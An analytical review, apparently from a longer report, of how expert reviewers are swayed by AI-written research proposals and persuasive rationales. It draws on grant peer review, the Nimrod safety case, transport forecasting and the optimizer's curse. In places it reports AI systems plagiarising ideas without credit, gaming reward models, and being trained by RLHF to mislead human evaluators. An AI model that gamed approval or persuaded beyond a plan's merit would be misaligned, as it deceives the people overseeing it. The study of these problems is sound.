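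The main exception is length, since the AI proposals were about 30% longer and experts seem to like detail. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research proposals, and their judgments of overall quality closely followed how specific each proposal was. When the two systems behind a pair had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The longer proposals may have been better in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length, but even if length explained the whole preference, its effect would be small.

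An AI-generated research idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" shows how a proposal can appeal to reviewers through the work it promises. It proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a language model's answers in different languages. A reviewer who read the proposal before it was carried out thought this analysis could be a major contribution. The researcher assigned to carry it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished work named the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. The AI system had needed only one sentence to promise the native speakers. A hospital bed plan could win votes in the same way by promising a senior doctor on every ward at night.

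That promise was in the design's experiment plan, not in the reasons for adopting it. Reviewers can therefore overrate a proposal even if its rationale adds nothing, because a design can include attractive features that nobody will fund. The Stanford template put a motivation next to each method, and no group of reviewers saw the method and experiment plan without the motivation.

### Looking for copied ideas

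To score an idea for novelty, a reviewer has to recall similar earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 NLP experts to presume that such work existed and look for it. The experts examined 50 AI-written documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the Stanford system, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, which automates research from idea to write-up.

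The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of a method from one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check. Those authors confirmed the claim for 24% of the documents. The figure was 36% when claims whose source authors could not be reached were included. Two of the four Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases, one scored 4 and the other 5.

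The Stanford system checked for copying by searching for similar papers and discarding proposals that matched one too closely. This removed only about 1% of proposals. In the first study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an existing paper as a reason to doubt an idea's novelty. A direct search still found borrowing in two of four proposals that the Stanford team had chosen to show the public.

This supports the suspicion that early reviewers overrated the novelty of AI ideas, but it does not show that AI ideas borrow more than human ones, because the experts examined no human proposals. People who presume plagiarism will also find more of it, and the authors who confirmed the claims had some interest in being recognised as the source. Much ordinary research combines two or three earlier methods, and reviewers in the first study made the same complaint about some human ideas. But a human author,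 unlike the AI, usually cites the papers involved, so a reviewer knows where to look.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and better models may write proposals that hold up better when carried out. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated both stages of the Stanford study with a newer model. Recent studies cover either how proposals are rated on paper or how they turn out.

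Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a much later Anthropic model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing hardware. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. A further attempt at one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

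Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches to the problem, so an expert who saw only the agents' plans might well have approved them. Within ten hours, however, the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and they built their papers around negative results. This failure differs from the one in the Stanford study, where the AI supplied only the idea and people did the work. A board that approves an AI system's plan and also lets that system carry it out would risk both failures.

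Kirgis and colleagues also observed how the agents responded to AI reviewers' criticism of their drafts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents mainly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and hardly ever redesigned the research. These changes did not win over the experts, one of whom called the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues collected no ratings of the plans before the work began, so they could not measure whether ratings fell once the plans were carried out.

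Computers can sometimes carry out research proposals and measure the results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) took 50 ideas each from GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models and had each model carry out its own. Many ran successfully, and the best beat the existing solutions. This works when a program can score the outcome. In those cases, a reviewer's ability to spot the best idea matters less because researchers can try all 50.

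*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of judgments made on paper, found the opposite of the first Stanford study. Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were proposals by six language models, four of them released in 2026, and half were research papers published that year. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 50 for expected success and the papers 71, but the AI proposals were only 4 points lower for presentation. The larger gap in expected success suggests that the reviewers expected something like the fall in ratings that Si and colleagues measured after AI proposals were carried out.

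The contrast does not show that reviewers have learned to discount AI ideas. The human papers had already succeeded well enough to be published, so they set a higher standard than ideas that researchers mostly thought up on the spot. Reviewers guessed that the document was AI-generated in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of the papers, so many could have marked a proposal down for its apparent source. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the low forecasts may have been too pessimistic.

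The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash resemble the Stanford pattern more closely. Its proposals scored higher than the published papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility and expected success. A reviewer who gave most weight to the first three qualities, as the Stanford reviewers did to excitement and novelty, would have preferred the AI proposals to research that people had finished and published. This evidence is only suggestive because there were about 16 proposals from each model.

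### Other sciences

The Stanford results cover one narrow kind of research, and scientists in other fields may look for different things. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. The hypotheses came from 26 language models, and 6,749 scientists replied.

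Researchers' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended most on how probable they thought it was, which had more than twice the weight of either novelty or feasibility. An AI system that persuades NLP researchers with new-sounding ideas might therefore be less persuasive to biologists, who were among the most averse to risk. Bao and colleagues suggest that biologists are more cautious because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences.

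This kind of caution could reduce false approvals, but it could also lead reviewers to reject good proposals. The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and less novel, so they might have been more likely to reject a correct hypothesis they had never considered. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses even though they did not rate them lower in quality, so at least some of their reluctance had little to do with quality.

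In a smaller evaluation reported in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts recommended pursuing AI-written hypotheses about persuasion in 76% of their ratings. Those who declined mostly found the hypotheses too obvious and did not object to the methods. Given the Stanford reviewers' experience with AI ideas, this high approval rate may not predict how the studies would turn out.

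## Expert review of grants, safety arguments and large projects

The Stanford reviewers' scores had no practical consequences, whereas grant panels, safety authorities and transport ministries decide whether plans go ahead, usually after reading a written case by someone who wants approval. People, rather than AI systems, wrote nearly all the cases that researchers have studied, and hardly any study randomly varied the rationale while keeping the plan the same. The record of these reviews is good evidence of how well experts judge plans on paper and how approval can go wrong, but poor evidence of what an AI system's reasons would add.

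### How far grant reviewers agree

If two experts read the same application and reach unrelated verdicts, those verdicts cannot both depend much on its merit. Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. At a reliability of 1, all reviewers give an application the same score, while at 0, one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

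For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 scientists reviewed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's own procedure. The estimated reliability of a single score was zero, with a 95% interval reaching 0.14. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. The reviewers followed their own standards consistently, but according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), they differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

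The estimate of zero probably overstates the problem, because NIH had funded all 25 applications, and measured agreement falls when the weak ones are missing. Suppose that a single score has a reliability of 0.23 across all applications and that merit is normally distributed. Among the best fifth, the variance in merit is only about 22% of that in the whole pool, so reliability drops to about 0.06, even though the reviewers are no less accurate.

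The figure of 0.23 comes from the Norwegian Research Council, one of four funders whose records Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed. They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications, good and bad. Funders average several scores, which helps. If one score has reliability r, the average of k independent scores has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

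| Funder | Reliability of one score | Average number of reviewers | Reliability of their average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Norwegian Research Council | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, and none of the four funders reached it. If a funder's reliability is 0.50 and it can afford a fifth of its applications, a second, equally large set of reviewers scoring the same applications would choose only about 44% of those that the first set chose, compared with 20% for a lottery. This estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed.

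Choosing better reviewers might not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that the scores of specialists in an application's subject differed by about 15% more than those of general panel members. They had expected specialists to agree more, but the specialists may have received the hardest applications. Scores from reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth differed by about 6% less than those of other panel members. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so replacing a few erratic ones would change little.

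Discussion makes reviewers agree, but perhaps only with others on their own panel. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, presented results from mock panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards. Between panels that had discussed the same applications, it was −0.05. The hospital board might similarly agree on a verdict with confidence, while another board given the same three pages agreed on the opposite one.

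Reviewers seem to agree more easily about bad applications than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81% to 82% of the poorer applications were good enough to fund, but on only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of this gap. If two reviewers each chose a fifth of applications at random to call fundable, each would reject 80% of the applications the other rejected but approve only 20% of those the other approved.

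The European Union's Marie Curie fellowships appear to be an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the three experts who judged each proposal, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. High quality is a better explanation for close scores than for high reliability, because three reviewers who each give every good proposal about 90 out of 100 agree closely without telling the proposals apart.

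If AI assistance removes the obvious faults from applications, more applications will fall in the range that reviewers find hardest to judge. High agreement among reviewers would not show that their judgments are accurate, because reviewers who all admired confident prose would also agree closely.

### Seeing that others disagree

Reviewers who cannot judge a proposal with confidence may rely on each other's judgment. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two real grant competitions at a US medical school. The 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals for research on human health, and the winners shared more than $250,000. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other experts, and could then revise their own. In the first competition, the researchers always set the range above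 or below the reviewer's score. In the second, they picked a low, middling or high range at random.

Compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points on scales that ran to 8 or 9, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Nobody changed a score in a small control group that saw only their own scores again. Lane and colleagues concluded that criticism carries more weight than praise, so sharing scores could favour proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths.

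The asymmetry is less certain than those two figures suggest. Reviewers who had given the top score could only see lower ones, and those who had given the bottom score could only see higher ones, so the full comparison mixes the effect of criticism with the effect of starting high. Reviewers whose first scores were in the middle could have seen either, and they cut their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. Other analyses of this group give a larger gap, up to 0.91 against 0.51, but going by the published standard errors, even that gap could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that other people's scores move reviewers in both directions.

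In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. When they had seen low scores, 85% of their comments were about the proposal's impact, methods or other criteria, compared with 62% when they had seen scores similar to their own and 74% when they had seen high ones. One reviewer who had given a 5 saw scores of 1 to 3, changed the 5 to a 3, and explained that the applicants had not controlled for something that strongly affects gut bacteria. The scores shown were invented, so the point had not come from another reviewer. The reviewer may have found a real flaw that a first reading had missed, or may have needed a reason for a change already made.

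By contrast, an AI system's rationale usually gives reasons to approve the design, so it does not prompt the reader to look again. In the MIT Solve experiment, reasons likewise had a clear effect only when the AI advised rejection. A single low score from a colleague might therefore do more to restart a board's search for faults than a three-page rationale in favour does to end it, though nobody has compared the two.

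### Promotional language and cheap prose

In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined tens of thousands of funded and unfunded applications to NIH, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Applications with a larger share of promotional words, such as "unique" or "groundbreaking", were up to twice as likely to be funded.

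The promotional language may have informed reviewers rather than misled them. Proposals with more of it were also more innovative by the researchers' measures, and the resulting papers were cited more. Applicants may praise their work more when it is better. The language would stop being informative if every applicant could easily add it, whatever the quality of the idea.

In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large universities, including proposals that weren't funded. They estimated how much AI had shaped each abstract by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and of versions of those 2021 abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Among NIH proposals from 2023 to 2025, those with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage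 points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile). There was no significant difference at NSF.

Investigators decided when to use AI, so the 4-point difference is an association. Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's proposals with that person's other proposals, which removes lasting differences in talent or reputation. But the same person might use AI more for safe, well-prepared projects, which would have done better anyway. There is some sign of this, since proposals with more AI involvement were closer in content to work that the agency had recently funded. When Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite old abstracts, the abstracts' closeness to funded work hardly changed. This suggests that the AI-assisted proposals differed in their ideas as well as their wording, whereas an experiment on rationales would have kept the ideas fixed.

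The NIH result also appears only in the comparison within investigators. Without that comparison, the estimate is at most about a third as large and is not significant. The comparison seems to count a proposal more than once if it has several investigators, even though they share one funding decision, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The NSF estimate has a wide 95% interval (−0.16 to 0.21 on the scale of the statistical model) that includes the NIH estimate of 0.19, so the data do not show that the two agencies respond differently.

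Measuring AI use from vocabulary is also getting harder. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases typical of language models in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT appeared, their frequency rose by 27% at NIH, 52% at NSF and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. It has since fallen well below its peak at NSF and the British funder. Researchers may be using AI less, or newer models may write less recognisably.

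Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, analysed about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before journals have reviewed them. More complex prose went with a higher chance of journal publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers with signs of AI writing. Publication is an imperfect measure of merit, and the comparison isn't an experiment, but a reviewer who took complex prose as a good sign would have been misled by the papers with signs of AI writing.

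Good prose used to be evidence of merit because it took effort to write, and more effort for people with muddled ideas. Suppose that 20 of 100 applications have merit. Without AI, 80% of these and 40% of the others read well, so 16 of the 48 that read well have merit, or 33%. With AI, those rates rise to 95% and 90%, and only 19 of the 91 that read well have merit. That is 21%, barely better than the 20% expected from picking at random. For a reviewer who judges by prose alone, sensitivity (d') falls from 1.09 to 0.36.

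AI also reduces the number of good applications rejected for poor writing. Without it, this reviewer would turn down four good applications that read badly, perhaps because the applicants were writing in a second language. With it, the reviewer would turn down only one. The harm comes mostly from reviewers who keep treating polished writing as a sign of quality after it has stopped being one.

### The Nimrod safety case

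Grant reviewers who make a mistake mostly waste money. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil often have to persuade a reviewer that a system will not kill people, and in Britain they usually do so with a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence and written solely to get the system approved, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In it, engineers typically list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable.

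On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had entered service more than 30 years earlier, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in the same compartment as fuel pipes. Designers had created the danger in stages, through the original duct, a later extension to it, and the in-flight refuelling equipment.

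Engineers and officials drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, did most of the analysis. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and dealt with the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case listed fire in the compartment as a hazard but rated it improbable, even though fuel leaks were common in the fleet. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought a competent one would have prevented the accident.

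Its gaps were obvious. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company's representatives deliberately did not disclose the scale of these gaps to the ministry when they presented the work as complete. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported signing off the work without reading any of them.

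According to Haddon-Cave, people found the safety case reassuring mainly because nearly everybody involved already believed the aircraft was safe, as it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document a fact. Each organisation could also take comfort from the others. The ministry had an experienced manufacturer and an independent adviser, the adviser assumed that the manufacturer knew its aircraft, and the manufacturer had a customer willing to accept the result.

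Several of the people who approved the Nimrod safety case had not studied its argument. They relied on the case existing, having the expected form and having gone through the expected people. A long, professional rationale for an AI-proposed design could win approval in the same way, without persuading anyone. Nguyen's argument that clarity ends inquiry does not fit this kind of failure very well.

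One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because it had exploded, and he already knew where the fire had started when he read its safety case. When a safety case leads engineers to fix a dangerous duct, there is no accident to prompt an inquiry.

### Does arguing for safety invite confirmation?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks careless work does not fully explain the Nimrod's problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people look for evidence that supports the conclusion they have set out to reach, and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so, and will miss things in the drawings that an engineer looking for ways it could kill somebody would notice. She recommends looking for dangers, as hazard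 analysis traditionally does, and worries that reviewers who start from a finished argument will miss what its author missed.

Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about safety cases that assume a system is safe and then set out to prove it. He nevertheless recommended reforming them by making them short, having the people who operate the system write most of the text, and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to danger.

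Other defenders build the search for faults into the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask authors to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they answered each one. On this view, confidence in a case should come from serious attempts to refute it that failed. Defenders can also point out that an engineer who fills in a checklist wants to pass just as much as one who writes an argument, and that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions, so an outsider can attack them.

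This reply works only if somebody has the time and motive to attack the argument, because an author who chooses the defeaters can choose ones that are easy to rebut. Leveson's psychological claim is plausible, and general research on confirmation bias supports it, but neither side seems to have the evidence to settle the dispute. That would require an experiment in which some reviewers read an argument for safety, others read a list of ways the same system could fail, and the researchers count how many planted hazards each group finds.

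In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for the training of frontier AI models. The people writing them would have no 30-year service record that could inform or mislead them.

### Costs, passengers and the projects that look best

Big construction projects are especially useful for studying approval because their forecasts can be compared with their results. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has spent decades making this comparison. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which he wrote with Skamris Holm and Buhl, covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. Nine out of ten had cost more than the forecast on which the government based its decision to build. The same three researchers compared forecast with actual traffic for 210 projects in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005).

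| Type of project | Average cost compared with forecast | Average traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% higher | 51% lower |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% higher | No separate figure |
| Roads | 20% higher | About 10% higher |

The cost figures exclude inflation. A rail line that matched both averages, and whose benefits rose in proportion to its passengers, would deliver about a third of the promised benefit for each pound spent (0.49/1.45 = 0.34). If the benefit in the written case were £1.50 per pound, the public would get about 51 pence. This is only a rough illustration, because the two averages come from different sets of projects, but it shows how a line that would return less than it costs can look clearly worth building.

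In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2009), Flyvbjerg argues that misleading forecasts distort which projects governments choose, as well as inflating budgets. Governments choose partly by comparing forecasts, so the projects with the most understated costs and overstated benefits look best on paper and win approval. A misleading proposal can beat an honest proposal for a better railway, so a finance ministry could approve the right number of railways and still build the wrong ones.

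That claim can't be fully tested with his figures, because they describe projects that governments built, and nobody knows what the rejected ones would have cost. The figures do show that governments approved projects using forecasts that were systematically too favourable, at least for rail.

### Deception, optimism or error

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded in 2002 that deception was the best explanation for the cost overruns. They reasoned that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as forecasters learned, but costs exceeded forecasts nine times in ten, with no improvement over 70 years. Promoters gain from a low estimate, and construction is well under way by the time anyone knows the true cost. Some direct testimony also supports this explanation. In *When Planners Lie with Numbers* (1989), the transport planner Martin Wachs described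 forecasters who had revised their figures under pressure from superiors until a project looked worthwhile.

Kahneman and Lovallo offer a more charitable, psychological explanation in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argue that planners base forecasts on the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. A planner who imagines each stage going roughly as intended will produce a low estimate and believe it. Flyvbjerg accepts that optimism plays a part, but in his later work he treats deception as more important where political pressure is strong.

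Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject both accounts as general explanations. They argue that projects change between the first estimate and the contract, as engineers learn about the ground and governments add stations or safety features, and that overruns are much smaller when measured from the contract. This is a fair point about whom to blame, but it matters less for judging approval, because the government decided to build based on the early estimate, and reviewers need to know how far they can trust that estimate.

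Regression to the mean may explain part of the fall in the Stanford scores, and it can occur without bias or dishonesty. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, point out that governments build the projects with the most attractive forecasts, and chance errors in those forecasts are more often favourable. For example, 90 projects might each have a true cost of £100 million, with forecasts of £80 million for 30 of them, £100 million for another 30 and £120 million for the rest. The average forecast is exactly right, but if the government builds only the 30 with the lowest forecasts, each will exceed its forecast by 25%.

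This weakens Flyvbjerg's argument from the pattern of errors, because selection would make honest errors look one-sided, and would keep doing so for 70 years if forecasts stayed equally noisy. But selection probably doesn't explain all of the errors. Unless governments pay little attention to traffic when choosing roads, selection should also produce roads with less traffic than forecast, but roads carried slightly more. Selection alone could leave rail lines with half their forecast passengers only if the forecasts were very inaccurate to begin with.

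The causes probably differ from project to project, and they call for different remedies. Penalties might deter lying but would not address selection, and training planners to be less optimistic would not help a ministry whose planners already know the true cost. A reviewer can correct a forecast using the record of similar past projects without knowing which cause applies.

### When an AI system writes the case

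An AI-proposed bed plan can fail in all of these ways. Its forecast may look attractive because somebody picked it from many drafts, its rationale may have only the form of a careful analysis, and the board's members may reach different verdicts if they vote before talking. But the three settings differ in what a persuasive rationale can do.

A grant agency with a fixed budget funds the same number of projects even if every application becomes more persuasive, but it chooses worse ones. In the earlier example, an agency that could afford 20 projects and drew them from the applications that read well would fund about seven with merit before AI and about four afterwards. A safety authority or a hospital board usually applies a standard rather than a quota. If it approved everything that read well, its approvals would rise from 48 to 91, of which only 19 would be deserved. Excess approval in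 the strict sense is therefore mainly a danger for reviewers without a quota, and grant studies are likely to miss it.

Human authors also face consequences if their proposals fail. A scientist who wins a grant has to do the work, and a reviewer can look up how the last project went. These consequences can be weak, since the forecasters Flyvbjerg studied were seldom penalized for being wrong, but an AI system faces none unless the people who submit its plans take responsibility for them.

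The comparison partly favours AI. An AI reviewer could have read every page of the Nimrod reports in minutes, and would very likely have noticed that nearly half the hazards were still open. It is less clear whether it would also have questioned the "improbable" rating, because the evidence against it was in the fleet's maintenance records and in the aircraft itself.

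## Choosing and training for approval

The hospital board sees one bed plan, but the AI system may have drafted a hundred and submitted the one most likely to win approval. Its developers may also have trained it on people's approval of earlier answers. Either practice makes the board more likely to receive a plan that reviewers overrate. Even if persuasive reasons sway reviewers only modestly, the effects can therefore be large.

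### The best of a hundred plans

Suppose that a reviewer gives each design an approval score

A = M + P,

where M is the design's merit and P is its persuasiveness, the amount by which the rationale pushes the score above or below merit. Both vary from design to design, independently of each other, along normal curves with a mean of zero. Rationales therefore don't inflate scores on average. They flatter some designs and undersell others.

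To find the merit that a given score implies, choose a number b so that M − bA is uncorrelated with A. Because M and P are independent, the covariance of M and A is just Var(M), so b has to be Var(M)/Var(A). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so M − bA averages zero whatever the score is. This gives

E[M | A] = A · Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(P)).

If merit and persuasiveness vary equally, merit accounts for half of any score, on average. If persuasiveness has twice the standard deviation of merit, it has four times the variance, and merit accounts for a fifth of the score on average.

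If the system drafts 100 plans and submits the one with the highest score, that score will average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. When M and P both have a standard deviation of 1, A has a standard deviation of √2, so the submitted plan's score averages 3.55 and its merit averages 1.77. In the table, the standard deviation of merit stays at 1 while that of persuasiveness varies.

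| Standard deviation of P | Average size of P, up or down, in all plans | Winner's approval score | Winner's merit | Winner's persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The errors cancel out across all the plans but not in the winner, as with the transport projects that Eliasson and Fosgerau described. As rationales vary more, the winner's score rises while its actual quality falls. A board that compared two AI systems by their highest-scoring plans would prefer the system in the last row to the one in the first.

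Suppose a plan is worth adopting only if its merit is above 1. The winner's score is almost always above 1, so a board that takes scores at face value approves nearly every winner. About 16% of those approvals are false when P has a standard deviation of 1, and about 45% when it has a standard deviation of 2. Since the board rejects almost no winners, these are also the levels of excess approval.

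More drafts widen the gap between score and merit. With 1,000 drafts and a standard deviation of 2 for P, the winner's score averages 7.25 and its merit 1.45. The merit is still higher than with 100 drafts, so under these assumptions the board gains from a wider choice, though much less than it thinks. If the system instead writes 100 rationales for one plan and submits the most persuasive, the board gains nothing. With a standard deviation of 1 for P, this raises the score by 2.51 on average without changing the plan.

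Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that choosing the best-looking of 30 options leads to disappointment of about twice the standard deviation of the estimates, and cites Smith and Winkler (2006) for the proof. The curse is a form of regression to the mean, which may also partly explain why the scores of AI research ideas fell after people carried them out.

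### When good designs are easier to defend

Merit and persuasiveness may not be independent. An author with a good plan has real evidence to cite, which should make the plan easier to defend. If M and P are correlated, the formula becomes

E[M | A] = A · (Var(M) + Cov(M, P)) / (Var(M) + Var(P) + 2 Cov(M, P)).

With standard deviations still at 1 for merit and 2 for persuasiveness, a correlation of 0.5 between the two raises the merit of the top-scoring of 100 plans from 1.12 to 1.90. Its score also rises, to 6.63, so the board chooses a better plan but overrates it by slightly more than before.

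With a correlation of −0.5, the winner still scores 4.34 but its merit averages zero, so the board would do just as well on average choosing a plan at random. At −0.75, the winner's merit averages −0.89, so choosing by approval is worse than choosing at random. This can happen only if persuasiveness varies more than merit.

Whether the correlation is positive probably depends on who wrote the rationale. Khanna and colleagues suggested that a language model explains wrong answers as richly as right ones. If so, the correlation would be near zero for AI rationales. It could also be negative, because an honest account of a good plan may be full of complications, while a system that optimizes for approval may devote the most effort to the rationales for its weakest plans.

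### Discounting a persuasive case

A reviewer who knows the variances can correct for all of this. In the last row of the table, she would multiply the score of 5.61 by a fifth and expect a merit of 1.12, which is right on average. She doesn't need to know how many drafts the system rejected, as long as it chose by the same score that she uses. The expected merit at a score of 5.61 is the same whether the plan was chosen from 100 drafts or was the only one, although a single draft would very rarely score so high.

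When all the plans come from one source, the discount doesn't change which plan wins, only whether the winner is good enough to adopt. But it can change the choice between plans from different sources. Suppose a ward manager's half-page plan scores 2, and managers' rationales have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The board should expect four-fifths of that score, or 1.6, to be merit, and so should prefer the manager's plan to an AI plan that scored 5.61.

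Few reviewers know the variances. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a setting where an organisation can estimate them. Technology companies such as Meta, where the researchers work, test product changes in randomised trials and launch the ones that look best, so the estimated benefits of launched changes are often too high. Their method derives the discount from data, and a hospital that adopts one bed plan a year has much less of it than a company that runs many trials.

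A wrong guess about the variances can lead to a large error in estimated merit. If the board thinks that persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, it will estimate the winning plan's merit at 2.80 instead of 1.12. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that errors usually go in this direction, because people who know little about a set of options tend to assume that the options' true values vary more than they do, and therefore discount too little.

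*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* goes further and argues that such corrections are often unrealistic, because people who understand a subject poorly should not express all their uncertainty as precise probabilities. This is a good reason to distrust an exact discount for the first AI-drafted bed plan a hospital sees, but a weaker reason to apply no discount, since taking the score at face value also requires a precise assumption, that persuasiveness doesn't vary.

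### From choosing to training

Unlike choosing among drafts, training changes the system that writes them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a language model's answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Training on ratings can make anything that reliably raises them more common, whether or not it reflects merit. One lucky score from a reviewer in a good mood can decide which of 100 plans wins, but training can build only on preferences that recur across ratings, such as a general liking for statistics or confident conclusions.

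Training can also make an old discount wrong. Suppose further training adds 4.49 to every plan's persuasiveness without changing its merit. A plan with a merit of 1.12 that used to score 5.61 now scores 10.10, and a reviewer who still divides the score by five estimates its merit at 2.02.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the equation A = M + P to RLHF, with the reward model's score as A and the true reward as M. It calls the resulting disappointment "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If independent noise were the only problem, the true reward would keep rising as long as the score did. In the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell, which shows that heavy optimisation can do more damage than the simple equation allows. The fall doesn't show that people would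 be misled, because, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the "true" reward came from another model that stood in for human raters.

### Training a model on imperfect approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people directly. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on two tasks. In one, a model was given a passage of several thousand words and a question about it, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

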